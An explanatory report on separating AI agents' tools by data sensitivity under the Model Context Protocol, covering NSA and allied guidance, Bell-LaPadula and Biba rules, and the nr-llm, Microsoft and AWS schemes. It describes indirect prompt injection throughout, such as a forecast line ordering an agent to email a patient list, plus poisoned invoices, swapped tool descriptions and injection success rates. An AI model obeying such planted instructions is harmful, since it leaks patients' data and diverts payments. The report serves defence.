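# Separating AI agents' tools by data sensitivity and verifying where new tools come from

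## Agents, tools and the two ways data can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop to carry out a task. The model chooses an action, the program performs it, and the model reads the result and chooses again. Most actions go through tools, which are functions outside the model, such as a database query, a web search or an email sender. An agent often has many tools, so it can read a public web page and a confidential record and then email anyone.

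An organisation can deal with that mixture by separating an agent's tools according to the sensitivity of the data behind them, and by checking where a new tool comes from before the agent uses it. Both security practices appear in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) published in May 2026. The protocol is the common open standard for connecting an agent's software to its tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024, and businesses in finance, law and software development now use it.

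### One request, from the user to the tools and back

In a hypothetical case, a hospital clerk asks an agent to look up Thursday's weather and, if snow is forecast, email the patients with morning appointments to offer them another day. The agent has a weather tool, a patient-records tool and an email tool. Each comes from its own MCP server, a program that offers tools. The agent connects to all three servers through a component called the MCP client.

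Before the model can choose a tool, it needs to know which tools exist, so the client sends each server a `tools/list` request. The server replies with each tool's name, a description in ordinary prose and an input schema, which specifies the parameters the tool expects (such as a city and a date for the weather tool). In the protocol's November 2025 edition (Model Context Protocol, 2025), a server can also notify the client that its list has changed, and the client then fetches the list again. This process, in which the agent learns at run time what it can do from whatever the servers send, is called dynamic tool discovery. The July 2026 edition removed the opening handshake and the session, so each request now stands alone, according to the changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server may also no longer vary its list from one connection to the next, although the list can still change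 over time.

The agent's software then puts these entries into the model's context, which is all the text the model receives each time it runs: the developer's standing instructions, the clerk's request, the tool descriptions and the result of every call so far. Whoever runs a server writes its tool descriptions, so if an outside company operates the weather server, that company's text is in the context before the agent has called any tool.

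Next the model picks a tool by writing out the tool's name and arguments. The model has no direct connection to any server, so the client turns its output into a `tools/call` message and sends it. In the sample message that Model Context Protocol (2026) published with the July edition, the tool is `search` and its one argument is the query "otters". The server runs the tool and returns the result, the client adds the result to the context, and the loop begins again.

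The loop runs several times for the clerk's request. The model calls the weather tool and reads that snow is likely. It calls the records tool and reads the names, addresses and appointment details of Thursday's patients. Then it calls the email tool once per patient. By the time it writes the first email, its context holds both a public forecast from an outside company and a list of hospital patients, and nothing in the protocol distinguishes them.

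### Instructions hidden in data

Suppose someone who can edit the forecast text adds a sentence telling its reader to send the patient list to an outside address. If the model follows that sentence, the attack is a prompt injection. The injection is indirect when the instructions are in content the agent reads while working, such as an email, a web page or a tool's output, and direct when an attacker types them into the prompt. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls the indirect kind agent hijacking.

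Databases once had a similar weakness. An attacker could type a fragment of database code into a web form, and the database would run it. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the user's values separately, so that the database never treats a value as code. A language model has no separate input for data. The developer's rules, the clerk's request, the tool descriptions and the forecast all reach it as a single sequence of text, and its next output depends on the whole sequence. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) write that instructions and data "share the same natural-language channel". Developers can wrap tool results in markers and train the model to ignore commands inside them. This makes the model less likely to obey those commands, but it can still do so because the tool results remain part of the same text as its instructions.

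Removing every instruction from incoming data would also not help, because users often want the agent to follow some of them. For example, a user may ask an agent to install a program by following the steps on its web page. Whether the agent should follow an instruction depends on who wrote it and what the user meant, and the agent may be unable to determine either from the text alone.

Current models resist planted instructions much better than older ones did, though the differences between them are very large. In a public competition whose results appeared in March 2026, 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, about 3%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Success was fairly hard to achieve because the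 agent had to do the harmful thing and also hide it from the user (Dziemian, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, 2026). The models tested are now some generations old.

The newest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests opened in December 2026 by Gray Swan, a security company that helped run the competition. Its prompt injection test gives an attacker up to 15 attempts. Attackers succeeded within that limit 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. They succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a model anyone can download. For Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, another downloadable model, *AI 作弊率测试出炉*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives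 a rate of 64.7%. A hospital that runs a downloadable model on its own machines, perhaps to keep patient data in the building, may therefore be using one of the models that are easiest to hijack.

In July 2026, prompt injection succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, according to a chart reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The 15-attempt rate matters because an attacker who can send one email can send fifteen. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, that rate would be 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0%. The lower measured rate suggests that the model is much weaker in some situations than in others. An attacker who finds a weak one should expect to succeed more often than the average.

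Software around the model can lower the rate further. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, in 129 test scenarios with a web browser, attacks on Opus 5 alone succeeded 3.7% of the time, and that none succeeded once Anthropic added a scanner for incoming text and a separate check that blocks dangerous actions. Those results cover only the 129 scenarios, and attackers can write others. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. When an organisation decides which tools to give an agent, it is prudent to assume that the model will occasionally follow the wrong person's instructions, and to limit what it can reach when that happens.

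### Secrets leaking out, and bad data getting in

The clerk's request can go wrong in two ways. Patient data can reach someone who has no right to it, which is a failure of confidentiality, or data from an untrustworthy source can determine what the agent does, which is a failure of integrity.

Confidentiality and integrity can fail independently. An agent might break confidentiality without any attacker by mistakenly mentioning one patient's diagnosis in an email to another. Integrity can fail without any secret leaking. Girrens and Wang give the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch a supplier's invoice and keep the details, and on Tuesday to pay it. An attacker has put their own bank account on the invoice, so the agent does exactly what the user asked, in the right order, and sends the money to the attacker.

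A false number in the invoice can cause harm without any planted command. A model that perfectly resisted injected instructions would still pay the invoice, so better scores on the tests above cannot fully solve the integrity problem. An integrity failure can also cause a confidentiality failure, as when a sentence in the weather forecast makes the agent send out the patient list.

### Classification and its two classical rules

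Long before agents existed, governments and companies kept data confidential mainly by sorting it into classes. The US government's levels of Confidential, Secret and Top Secret reflect how much damage disclosure could do to national security. A company might use public, internal, confidential and restricted, and laws add other categories, such as health records. Someone responsible for the data assigns its class, which determines where the data may be stored, who may open it and how it may be sent.

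Organisations have traditionally relied heavily on separate systems to protect sensitive data. The US military runs different networks for secret and unclassified traffic, and a hospital keeps patient records in a system with its own logins. People moved information between such systems, and organisations managed them with vetting, training and the threat of dismissal. A nurse who has just read a patient's chart can look up the weather with little risk of putting the chart in the search box.

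Programs are harder to trust than nurses. In the 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, of the US research corporation MITRE, turned military classification into rules that a computer could enforce. Write C(x) for the confidentiality level of x, where a higher value means more secret. For a running program *s* and a file or other destination *o*:

- *s* may read *o* only if C(s) ≥ C(o): no reading above one's level.
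- *s* may write to *o* only if C(s) ≤ C(o): no writing below it.

A program running at the internal level may not open a health record, and one running at the health-record level may not post to a public web page.

The ban on writing down guards against hidden code in the programs people run. A cleared officer may be discreet, but a program the officer runs might contain code that copies secret files to a public folder. The rule blocks the copy even if nobody finds the code. An agent that follows a planted instruction is much like that program, because it uses the user's access for someone else's purposes.

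Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, turned the rules upside down to protect integrity. Write I(x) for how far one trusts x, where a higher value means more trust:

- *s* may read *o* only if I(s) ≤ I(o): no reading below one's level of trust.
- *s* may write to *o* only if I(s) ≥ I(o): no writing above it.

A payment program may not take an account number from an anonymous email, and a program that processes anonymous emails may not change the payment ledger.

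Together, the rules let data move from x to y only if C(x) ≤ C(y) and I(x) ≥ I(y), which means the destination must be at least as secret as the source and no more trusted. A single scale of secrecy does not cover every case. For example, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, want agents never to send customer A's data to customer B, although both customers' files are equally secret. Bell and LaPadula's full model handles this by adding categories to the levels, so that a program needs both a high enough level and the right category.

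Biba's rule limits agents' usefulness, since much of it comes from acting on outside information. Girrens and Wang built a system that checks both rules before any tool runs and tested it on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with planted attacks. The attack they tested never succeeded against the system, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because the integrity check rejected plans that passed outside data to more trusted actions.

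### What a shared context does to classification

Classification relies on keeping data of different classes in different places, or at least on checking data that moves between them. An agent's context has no internal boundaries. The records system presumably checked the agent's login before handing over Thursday's patient list, but it could not control the list after that. The list's classification stayed in the database. Only the text entered the context, and the model can quote, shorten or translate it, or combine it with anything else in the context.

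The rules show how bad the position is. A context is as secret as the most secret thing in it and as trustworthy as the least trusted thing in it. If d₁ to dₙ are the items the model has read:

C(context) = max C(dᵢ), and I(context) = min I(dᵢ).

After the weather call, the clerk's agent's context is public, and it is untrusted because the forecast comes from outside. After the records call, the context is as sensitive as a health record and still untrusted. The agent should not write the secrets it now holds to less secret places, and the untrusted text it has read should not influence anything important. Sending an email could break both rules.

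A harmless-looking lookup could also leak data. A weather tool takes a city as its argument, but if the schema accepts any text, the model can write anything there, including a patient's name. Every call sends its arguments to a server, so even a call meant to read data is also a write. Under Bell and LaPadula's rule, the agent may check the weather and then open the patient list, but once it has opened the list, it may no longer check the weather with an outside service in the same context. A separate login check on each tool would not detect this violation, because whether the second call is allowed depends on the order of the calls.

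MCP does not keep track of any of this. The NSA observes that a client can freely share information between servers that have no direct connection to each other, and that overlapping contexts can leak or blend from one task into another. The problem can also develop gradually. In the NSA's example, a developer sets up a simple weather server without restrictions, which makes sense for weather data, and someone later repurposes it to handle sensitive data about the people or assets at a location.

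One remedy is to give public and sensitive tools to different agents with different contexts, which is the idea behind the NSA's advice to group tools by data class. Another is to keep a label on each item of data, so that software can check the data in a particular call without treating the entire context as secret and untrusted.

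## What the NSA's 2026 guidance asks for

The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center released an information sheet on MCP on 20 May 2026 (NSA, 2026). One of the sheet's nine groups of recommendations, the four-paragraph "Design for boundaries", covers both separating tools by data class and checking where new tools come from. The sheet is advisory and was written mainly for national security systems and defence contractors, though any organisation that uses MCP can apply it.

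The NSA points out that, according to MCP's own documentation, the protocol cannot enforce its security principles, so the organisation has to carry out each clause itself. The NSA examined the November 2025 edition, and the July 2026 edition has narrowed some of the gaps but not others.

### Trust zones and what passes between them

The NSA first tells organisations to define boundaries between the agents, plugins, models and users in an MCP system. Each belongs in a trust zone with its own assumptions and controls. A "plugin" here is roughly a tool, meaning a component that runs a command, queries a database or calls an outside service.

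Trust zones make up for weak access control. MCP does not tie a connection to anyone's identity unless a developer adds that feature, and according to the NSA many implementations have no login. Those with a login often do not separate permission to read data from permission to change or delete it. MCP also gives clients and servers no way to exchange role permissions when they connect. Hospitals, for example, commonly let nurses open charts but limit receptionists to the appointment book. A records server that receives a request from an agent may have no way to determine which of the two the agent is working for.

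The July 2026 edition partly fixes this. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a client that connects over the web to a protected server to attach an access token to every request, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other server. Tokens carry scopes, which are named permissions such as `files:read`. If an agent tries something its scopes do not cover, the server should refuse and name the missing scope, which the client can then request. But authorization is still optional. Each server also chooses its own scope names, and `files:read` does not show whether the files are public brochures or patient charts.

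As an example of a boundary, the NSA says data from a user-facing plugin "should not be blindly accepted by a privileged backend model". A user-facing plugin might be a chat window or a web form, where a stranger can type anything. A privileged model is one whose output can trigger sensitive tools. The NSA is concerned about implicit trust, in which one agent treats another's output as valid and a task passes from server to server without checks on its origin, scope or intent. For example, text that a front-desk agent copied from a form can then reach the billing agent as an instruction.

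Elsewhere in the sheet, the NSA lists checks that software can run on a value before accepting it. The software can test the value against a schema and an expected range, limit its length, scan it for forbidden words and hidden instructions, and refuse to forward it when its source is unclear. These checks should catch malformed input and crude injections, but they do much less against a false value in the correct format, such as the false account number on the supplier's invoice. A strict schema does limit what false content can get through, since a field that accepts only a date can carry a wrong date but not an order to export the patient list.

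### Tools that appear at run time

The NSA wants organisations to treat dynamic tool discovery with caution unless they combine it with origin verification or authorization checks. The main gap is that many clients ask for the user's consent before connecting to a server, but the server can often gain new capabilities or reach new data later without another prompt. The NSA cites a demonstration involving WhatsApp in which a server replaced a harmless tool description with a malicious one after installation. It also describes attackers who gave their code the name of a legitimate tool, so that software looking up tools by name in public registries loaded it.

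The NSA joins origin verification and authorization with "or", but they are different checks. Origin verification establishes who published a tool and whether anyone has altered it, while authorization establishes whether a particular agent, working for a particular person, may use it. A billing tool from a reputable vendor can pass origin verification even if a receptionist's agent has no legitimate reason to call it. The receptionist may be authorized to use the appointment tool, but that is no protection if someone altered the tool last night. An organisation that does only one check follows the NSA's wording but can miss problems the other would catch.

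The July 2026 edition helps mostly with authorization. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lets a server tailor its tool list to the token sent with a request, so that an agent learns only of tools its scopes permit. The edition helps much less with verifying where tools come from. Tool names should be unique within one server, but two servers can each offer a tool called `search`. The name a server gives for itself may not be unique either, and clients should not rely on it to tell tools apart. When a server changes its list, the client does not have to ask the user again. The protocol's maintainers recommend that a person always be able to refuse a call, but this helps only if that person can recognise a bad one.

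### Data classes, local servers and a filter on the way out

The NSA suggests that organisations align "tools and models" with data classification zones. Public tools, such as a weather lookup, can form a group that handles public data. Organisations should explicitly control and segregate access to tools that handle sensitive data, such as national security information, health records and financial information. MCP has no way to isolate services from one another, and its servers often don't separate tasks or data, so the weather server in the NSA's example could end up handling sensitive data.

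Including models in this clause makes sense because an outside company that hosts a model receives any patient chart included in the context. The clinic therefore needs to decide which classes of data that model may see, even though a model does not remember one request when it handles the next and could serve two zones if the software kept their contexts apart.

The NSA advises organisations to always prefer a local instance of an MCP server for private data. If an outside company ran a clinic's records server, it would learn the name of each patient the agent looked up.

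A local server poses a different danger because it runs on the user's own machine with the same privileges as the client, according to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*. A malicious one can execute commands and read or destroy the user's files. The document recommends a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the program gets only the files and network connections it needs, and the NSA also recommends sandboxing. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) requires clients that offer one-click installation to show the exact command they are about to run, warn the user and wait for approval. The rule covers only new installations. Users who can't read code have little basis for refusing a command, and Delimarsky concedes that users may approve malicious ones despite the warning.

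A clinic can avoid much of this by taking "local" to mean a locked-down machine that it controls, rather than the receptionist's laptop. The NSA does not specify which it means. A local server can still connect to the internet, so running it locally does little unless the clinic monitors outgoing traffic.

For that traffic, the NSA's last clause recommends either a filtering proxy, such as Squid or tinyproxy, or data loss prevention software, which scans outgoing material for sensitive content. A filtering proxy is a program that sits between the MCP system and the outside world and permits connections only to listed addresses by listed methods. The recommendation addresses the client's freedom to pass anything it holds to any server. An address list would stop an agent from sending the patient list to an unknown site, but not from including a patient's name in a query to the permitted weather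 service. Data loss prevention software might catch the name, and tests described later in this report measure how often such filters succeed.

More specialised proxies that understand MCP messages exist, but the NSA calls them limited and still maturing, and urges caution when they handle sensitive data. The July edition of MCP makes filtering easier. Requests sent over the web must now carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can allow the weather tool and block the email tool without opening the message (Model Context Protocol). This creates a new weak point if the header names one tool and the message another. SecurityWeek reported that the security company Akamai listed such mismatches among the flaws it expects in the new edition, and concluded that security decisions are moving from the protocol to server developers and platform operators. MCP defines an error for the mismatch,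 but this protects a clinic only if its server checks that the header and message agree.

### A clinic with five tools

To illustrate the clauses, suppose a clinic's AI assistant has a weather tool, a reader for messages that people submit through the clinic's web form, a patient-record lookup, a billing tool and an outgoing email tool. The clinic uses two data classes, public and patient, and two levels of trust, outside and clinic. Bills count as patient data because they name treatments.

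Each tool needs more than one label because data flows both into and out of it. The clinic has to decide how sensitive and how trustworthy the tool's results are, how sensitive the data it receives may be, and how trustworthy the context behind a call must be.

| Tool | Zone | Its results are | May receive up to | Needs a context trusted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Public | public, outside | public | outside |
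| Web-form reader | Front desk | patient, outside | patient | outside |
| Patient-record lookup | Records | patient, clinic | patient | clinic |
| Billing | Records | patient, clinic | patient | clinic |
| Outgoing email | Exit | public, clinic | public | clinic |

Anyone can write in the web form, so the clinic cannot trust its contents, but they are also as private as a chart because patients describe their symptoms there. The form cannot share a zone with the weather tool, which sends queries to an outside company, or with the records, because a stranger's message should not determine whose chart the agent opens. Outgoing email gets its own zone because it can reach anyone.

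The context takes the highest data class and the lowest trust of anything in it, as before. The agent may then call a tool *t* only if

C(context) ≤ the class *t* may receive, and I(context) ≥ the trust *t* needs.

A staff request that names no patient starts the context at public and clinic. From there, the permitted calls are as follows.

| Called so far | Weather | Web form | Records | Billing | Email |
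|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weather | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Web form | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Records or billing | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Email | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The order of the calls matters, as it did for the hospital clerk's agent, and the restrictions accumulate. After reading a chart and a web form, the agent can only read more web forms.

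If a patient uses the form to ask for a copy of her March bill, the agent should read the message, find the patient, fetch the bill and email it to her. It can read the message but can't open the records, because an untrusted context has no access to them. If a receptionist typed the request instead, the agent could fetch the bill but not send it. The rules correctly block an attacker who wants someone else's bill, but they also block the patient from getting her own.

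Two limited transfers between the zones would make the task possible again. The first goes from the front desk to the records zone. A model whose only tool is the form reader turns the message into a request type from a short list, a patient number and a month. Ordinary code checks the format of each field and discards the rest of the message, so no sentence written by a stranger reaches the records zone. The second transfer goes from the records zone to the patient, through a new tool the clinic writes, `send_bill`, which accepts only a patient number and a month. The clinic's own code fetches the bill, looks up the email address on file and attaches the bill to a fixed message. The tool returns to the agent only whether the message was sent.

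Suppose a stranger enters another patient's number, or a hidden instruction causes the form-reading model to do so. That patient receives a copy of her own bill, and a limit of one copy a day would contain the nuisance. The safety of the arrangement now depends on the address on file. If the clinic later added a similar crossing for changes of address, an attacker could change the address and then request the bill. Each crossing might look harmless to the person who approved it, so someone has to review them together. A receptionist could handle changes of address by phoning the patient on the number already on file.

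The hospital clerk's snow-day request from the previous section needs much the same treatment. Code would reduce the forecast to a yes-or-no answer about snow, and a tool would send a message with fixed wording to the addresses on file.

### The stricter line of six agencies

On 1 May 2026, nineteen days before the NSA's sheet, CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, announced guidance written with the NSA and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), the six agencies tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and say that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

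Under that rule, the clinic's assistant would lose the record lookup, the billing tool, and probably the form reader. It could still check the weather and email the staff about an early closing. The NSA's sheet instead assumes that some agents will handle health and financial records, and explains how to separate the tools. Both documents carry the NSA's name, and the later one refers readers to the earlier one for general advice.

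The six agencies' detailed advice is less strict than that sentence. They recommend deploying agents in phases with gradually increasing access, splitting duties between roles such as a "Reader" and an "Actuator", and requiring several agents and a human to approve high-stakes actions. The approval requirement would be pointless if agents never took such actions. In their conclusion, the agencies advise *beginning* with low-risk tasks, and they link their caution to the immaturity of current security practices, evaluation methods and standards. The sentence makes most sense as a limit for now, which an organisation might raise as it gains evidence, although the agencies do not describe what evidence would be enough.

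One scenario in the guidance is a good argument for the strict limit. An organisation gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, gains all of the agent's access, and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the trusted agent did everything. Even an organisation that had carefully classed each tool might have labelled the compromised one harmless. Keeping the agent away from contracts and payments would have prevented the loss, whatever the labels. The agencies also warn that current evaluations make reliable validation of agent security nearly impossible, so an organisation would struggle to show that its zones work.

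There is also often a simpler way to do the job, and the six agencies urge organisations to consider the full range of solutions for repetitive tasks. In the clinic's bill request, once the crossings are narrow enough to be safe, ordinary code does nearly everything. The model only reads a message and fills in three fields, so a form with three boxes could replace it.

The case for the NSA's approach is that many organisations will not keep agents away from sensitive data. The NSA notes that people are already connecting agents to electronic health records. Advice to stay away gives those organisations no next step, whereas zones reduce the damage when a model follows the wrong person's instructions. Limiting agents to non-sensitive tasks also requires someone to decide which tasks those are, and the answer can change when someone repurposes a tool. A three-box form cannot do everything either.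 An assistant that summarises a long chart for the treating doctor needs a model and sensitive data, but not email or the web.

That suggests a small clinic is better off following the six agencies' guidance if it cannot enforce zones in software and would rely on staff remembering which agent is for what. A hospital with engineers who can block calls between zones has reason to follow the NSA's guidance one task at a time, starting with tasks whose results stay inside the records zone.

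### What the sheet leaves undefined

The NSA tells organisations to align tools with data classes but does not say who should assign the classes. Government data often arrives with a marking. At the clinic, the records manager knows how sensitive a chart is but probably not what a tool's code does with it. The tool's developer knows the code but benefits from a label that lets people use the tool everywhere. MCP lets servers attach annotations about a tool's behaviour, but clients must treat these as untrusted unless they already trust the server.

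The sheet has no rule for a tool that handles more than one class of data. Outgoing email, for example, can carry any class. The clinic above allowed only public data in email, and then had to build a separate tool for bills. If it had classed email by the most sensitive data it might carry, the email tool would have been in the records zone, where a hijacked agent could have read the charts and sent them anywhere. The GitHub server that the NSA cites has a similar problem, because one grant of access covered both public and private repositories. Sometimes an organisation can split such a tool, or have the server list different tools for different tokens. A search tool that covers a whole file store is harder to split, because the sensitivity of each result depends on what the search finds.

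The word "blindly" is just as open to interpretation. A keyword scan and the clinic's three fields would both arguably meet the NSA's wording, but they provide very different protection.

The NSA also does not define what counts as verifying a tool's origin. It could mean that the tool comes from a known web address, a registry lists it, its publisher signed it or someone at the clinic read its code. Elsewhere in the sheet, the NSA suggests enrolling approved servers in a registry, signing messages and logging cryptographic fingerprints of results, but it does not say which of these, if any, would make a newly discovered tool safe to use. The six agencies are more concrete. They want organisations to restrict agents to approved tools and versions, and to verify these regularly as secure, so every update would need approval before agents could use it. They also want components to be up to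 date, so the clinic has to approve updates quickly or it will be running old code with known flaws. Neither document specifies how often "regularly" is, and an MCP server may change its list of tools at any time.

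## Giving every tool a data class: three working schemes

The NSA tells organisations to sort their tools by data class, but leaves them to choose the classes, assign them and decide how software should use them. nr-llm, an open-source extension that adds language models to websites built on the TYPO3 content management system, compares each tool with the model that will read the tool's output. Microsoft's product for businesses building agents compares the tools in an agent with one another. Amazon Web Services (AWS) advises customers to keep a list of approved tools with a data class for each, and to block agents' calls to any tool not on the list.

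### nr-llm: a ceiling for each model provider

The German company Netresearch develops nr-llm, a website extension. An administrator connects the site to one or more model providers, and every AI feature on the site uses those connections. A provider may be an outside service such as OpenAI or a model running on the site's own machine. The extension's agent has maintenance tools that can search the site's pages, read its source code, list its user accounts or fetch its latest error message.

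Before July 2026, nr-llm relied on denylists to keep secrets away from models. These lists named the database tables that no tool could read, the field names that suggested passwords and the configuration files to withhold. Every audit found a name that the lists had missed, and the developers once extended them with six patches in one day. Netresearch's architecture decision record *ADR-094* (2026), a short document recording a design choice and its reasons, calls the approach "a race against every future field name".

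The extension also offered the same 38 tools, out of 41, by default whichever provider was in use. Some of those 38 return the server's environment variables (settings that often include passwords), its PHP configuration and the text of its error messages. With a local model, that data stays on the site's own machine, but with an outside service the same tool call sends it to another company. Longer denylists would not have fixed this fault, because a denylist can record that a name is dangerous but not where the data is going.

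Netresearch's fix was to label both ends. Each tool has a data class on an ordered scale of six, from `publicContent` up to `secretAdjacent`, the class for material close to passwords and keys. Each model provider has one of four trust zones: `local`, `privateHosted`, `externalEu` or `externalGlobal`. A zone sets a ceiling, which is the highest class of data that an agent may collect while using that provider. In pseudocode:

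```
function may_use(tool, setup, user):
    data_class = tool's own class, if declared
                 else the default class of tool's group
                 else secretAdjacent

    zones   = zone of the main provider
              and of every backup provider
              (an undeclared zone counts as externalGlobal)
    ceiling = highest class allowed in the least trusted zone

    return tool is registered
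       and tool is switched on
       and user may run tool
       and setup allows tool's group
       and data_class <= ceiling
```

The first four conditions already existed, and the last line is new. The backup providers matter because nr-llm can switch to another provider when the first one fails. If they weren't checked, an agent could collect secrets on a local model and then, after a crash, pass the whole conversation to an outside one. The drawback is that an administrator who adds an outside backup only for reliability loses the sensitive tools even while the local model is working.

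Suppose an administrator runs the agent first on a local model and then on an outside service in the `externalGlobal` zone. The first three tools below appear in Netresearch's *Running tools*, and the fourth is a hypothetical add-on whose developer never gave it a class.

| Tool | What it returns | Local model | Outside service |
|---|---|---|---|
| `site_rag_query` | Passages from the site's public pages | yes | yes |
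| `get_last_exception` | The newest error, with nearby source code | yes | no |
| `get_env_raw` | All environment variables, passwords included | no | no |
| Newsletter add-on, unclassified | Subscribers' names and addresses | yes | no |

The second row shows the original fault, now corrected. `get_env_raw` fails in both columns because it is disabled by default, not because of the class ceiling. If the administrator gave the local model an external backup, the "Local model" column would match the other one.

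Netresearch fixed the classes of nr-llm's own tools in the program code, where administrators cannot change them, so that nobody could relabel a tool to get it past the ceiling. But administrators do declare each provider's zone, and the software cannot check where a provider really runs. An administrator who labels OpenAI `local` gives it every tool that is switched on. This still leaves fewer chances for error, because the administrator answers one question per provider, about something they are likely to know.

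The rule covers less than the clinic's labels in the previous section, since it protects only confidentiality, and only against the model provider. An agent running on a local model can read an error message and then paste it into a query to a remote translation tool, because the ceiling never compares one tool with another. Other controls have to cover that route. Most built-in tools cannot make network requests at all, and a later one that fetches pages from other websites is off by default. Tools from a remote MCP server need a person's approval unless an administrator has waived it.

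Netresearch admits that a single scale also merges questions that should be separate. The account tools return details of the site's staff, which are personal data under European law but hardly secret in the way a password is. The tools went into `secretAdjacent` because the scale had no better place for them. The scale also can't express a rule such as "editorial content, but only within the EU", because editorial content ranks low in secrecy wherever it goes.

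### Microsoft: connector groups that cannot share an agent

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's product for building agents with little or no programming. It belongs to the Power Platform, a set of tools that office staff use to make their own apps and automations. Its agents use ready-made links called connectors to reach other services, such as a SharePoint file store, an email account or a weather service.

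In Microsoft's scheme, an administrator can write a data policy that sorts connectors into three groups: business, for sensitive data; non-business, for everything else; and blocked, which nobody may use. Data cannot pass between groups, so all the connectors in one agent must come from the same group. If an agent mixes groups, Microsoft says, the person building it gets an error message and a downloadable list of violations, and the Publish button is disabled.

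The hospital clerk's snow-day agent could not exist under this policy if the weather connector were non-business and the patient records were business. The clerk would need two agents and would have to carry the forecast from one to the other. Microsoft's rule is stricter than Bell and LaPadula's, which lets an agent check the weather and then open the records but not the reverse, because under Microsoft's the order of calls makes no difference. Since the policy forbids the combination before the agent runs, no software has to track what the agent has read, and a planted instruction cannot change the outcome.

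This protection doesn't apply within a group, so the clinic still has a problem with outgoing email. If email is in the business group, an agent could email charts to a stranger, but if it is in the non-business group, no agent that reads charts can send email at all. A compromise is to allow only listed addresses, which Microsoft supports for web requests and for SharePoint sites and public websites used as knowledge sources.

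Since early 2025 Microsoft has enforced data policies for every customer organisation and no longer supports exemptions for particular agents. Apps and agents check for policy changes periodically, so a new rule usually applies within an hour but can take up to 24 hours in the largest organisations, according to Microsoft's *Data policies*. An agent that breaks the new rule may keep running until then.

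A larger gap is that every connector is open to everyone who builds agents until an administrator writes a policy, as Microsoft acknowledges in its security guidance. Another is that the older policies cannot block certain core connectors, including SharePoint and the business database Dataverse. Many of these connectors now offer tools through MCP. Blocking an ordinary connector, however, also cuts off the MCP tools that rely on it.

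Microsoft's replacement, advanced connector policies, can block any certified connector, including MCP connectors, and can disable individual actions within a connector. The feature reached general availability on 4 June 2026, according to a Microsoft notice reposted by the IT company itelio. Microsoft later updated the notice to say that it had disabled the feature and would announce a new date.

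Microsoft dropped the business and non-business groups from the new policies for clarity. Once an administrator switches these policies on, every certified connector is off until someone allows it. That is a better default, but a list of permitted connectors does not record which ones must stay apart. If the weather service and the patient records are both on the list, one agent can have both. An organisation could restore the separation by giving public and sensitive work separate environments, each with its own list. It could also keep the older policies running alongside, as Microsoft advises during the transition, at least for custom connectors. An optional mode that skips the older policies would remove the rule against mixing groups.

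### AWS: a register that the software enforces

AWS advises customers who build agents on its cloud to keep a central registry with an entry for every tool. Each entry records the tool's name, approved version, required permissions, data class, the date of its last security review and the date that review expires (*AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments*).

In the clinic, the entry for the patient-record lookup might list version 2.3 as approved, class the tool as patient data and set its review to expire in May. If the vendor releases version 2.4 in December, agents stay on 2.3 until someone reviews the update. If nobody repeats the review by May, an automated process removes the tool.

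All of this depends on software refusing tools that are not in the registry. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* lists registries kept as static documents among the common failures, because agents can keep finding and using tools that nobody has reviewed. AWS recommends sending every call through its gateway product and having a policy engine check each one. The policies are written in Cedar, AWS's language for access rules, and the engine refuses any call that no policy permits. The gateway alone gives customers very little control, because it makes a newly added tool available at once to every agent that can reach it.

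Programmers often connect agents to MCP servers from their own machines, outside that gateway. For them, AWS suggests a list of approved servers that the programming software downloads at startup and typically re-reads every 24 hours. The software blocks servers missing from the list and shuts down any that an administrator has removed. A bad server could therefore keep running on a laptop for most of a day after an administrator removes it from the list, whereas the policy engine checks every call.

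AWS includes the data class in each entry but does not specify what a policy should do with it. The conditions it describes cover who is making the call and with what parameters, but not what the agent has already read. The clinic could write a policy that denies the front-desk agent every tool classed as patient data. Without such a policy, the class only informs the next reviewer. Of the three schemes, AWS's is the strongest at establishing that someone examined this version of a tool, but the weakest at keeping data of different classes apart.

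### What happens to a tool nobody classified

| | nr-llm | Microsoft's connector groups | AWS's registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the class | Developers, in code; administrators for remote MCP servers | Administrators | The customer's security reviewers |
| When software enforces it | When it selects the tools for a run | When someone builds or publishes the agent, and at run time | At each call, if the customer has written policies |
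| Is the model classed too? | Yes, by its provider's trust zone | No | No |
| A tool with no class | Top class, so local models only; a remote server supplies no tools | Default group, normally non-business | Refused if unregistered, provided that a default-deny policy is on |

Only nr-llm follows the NSA's suggestion to give models as well as tools a data class. The other two schemes leave the customer to decide separately which models may receive sensitive data.

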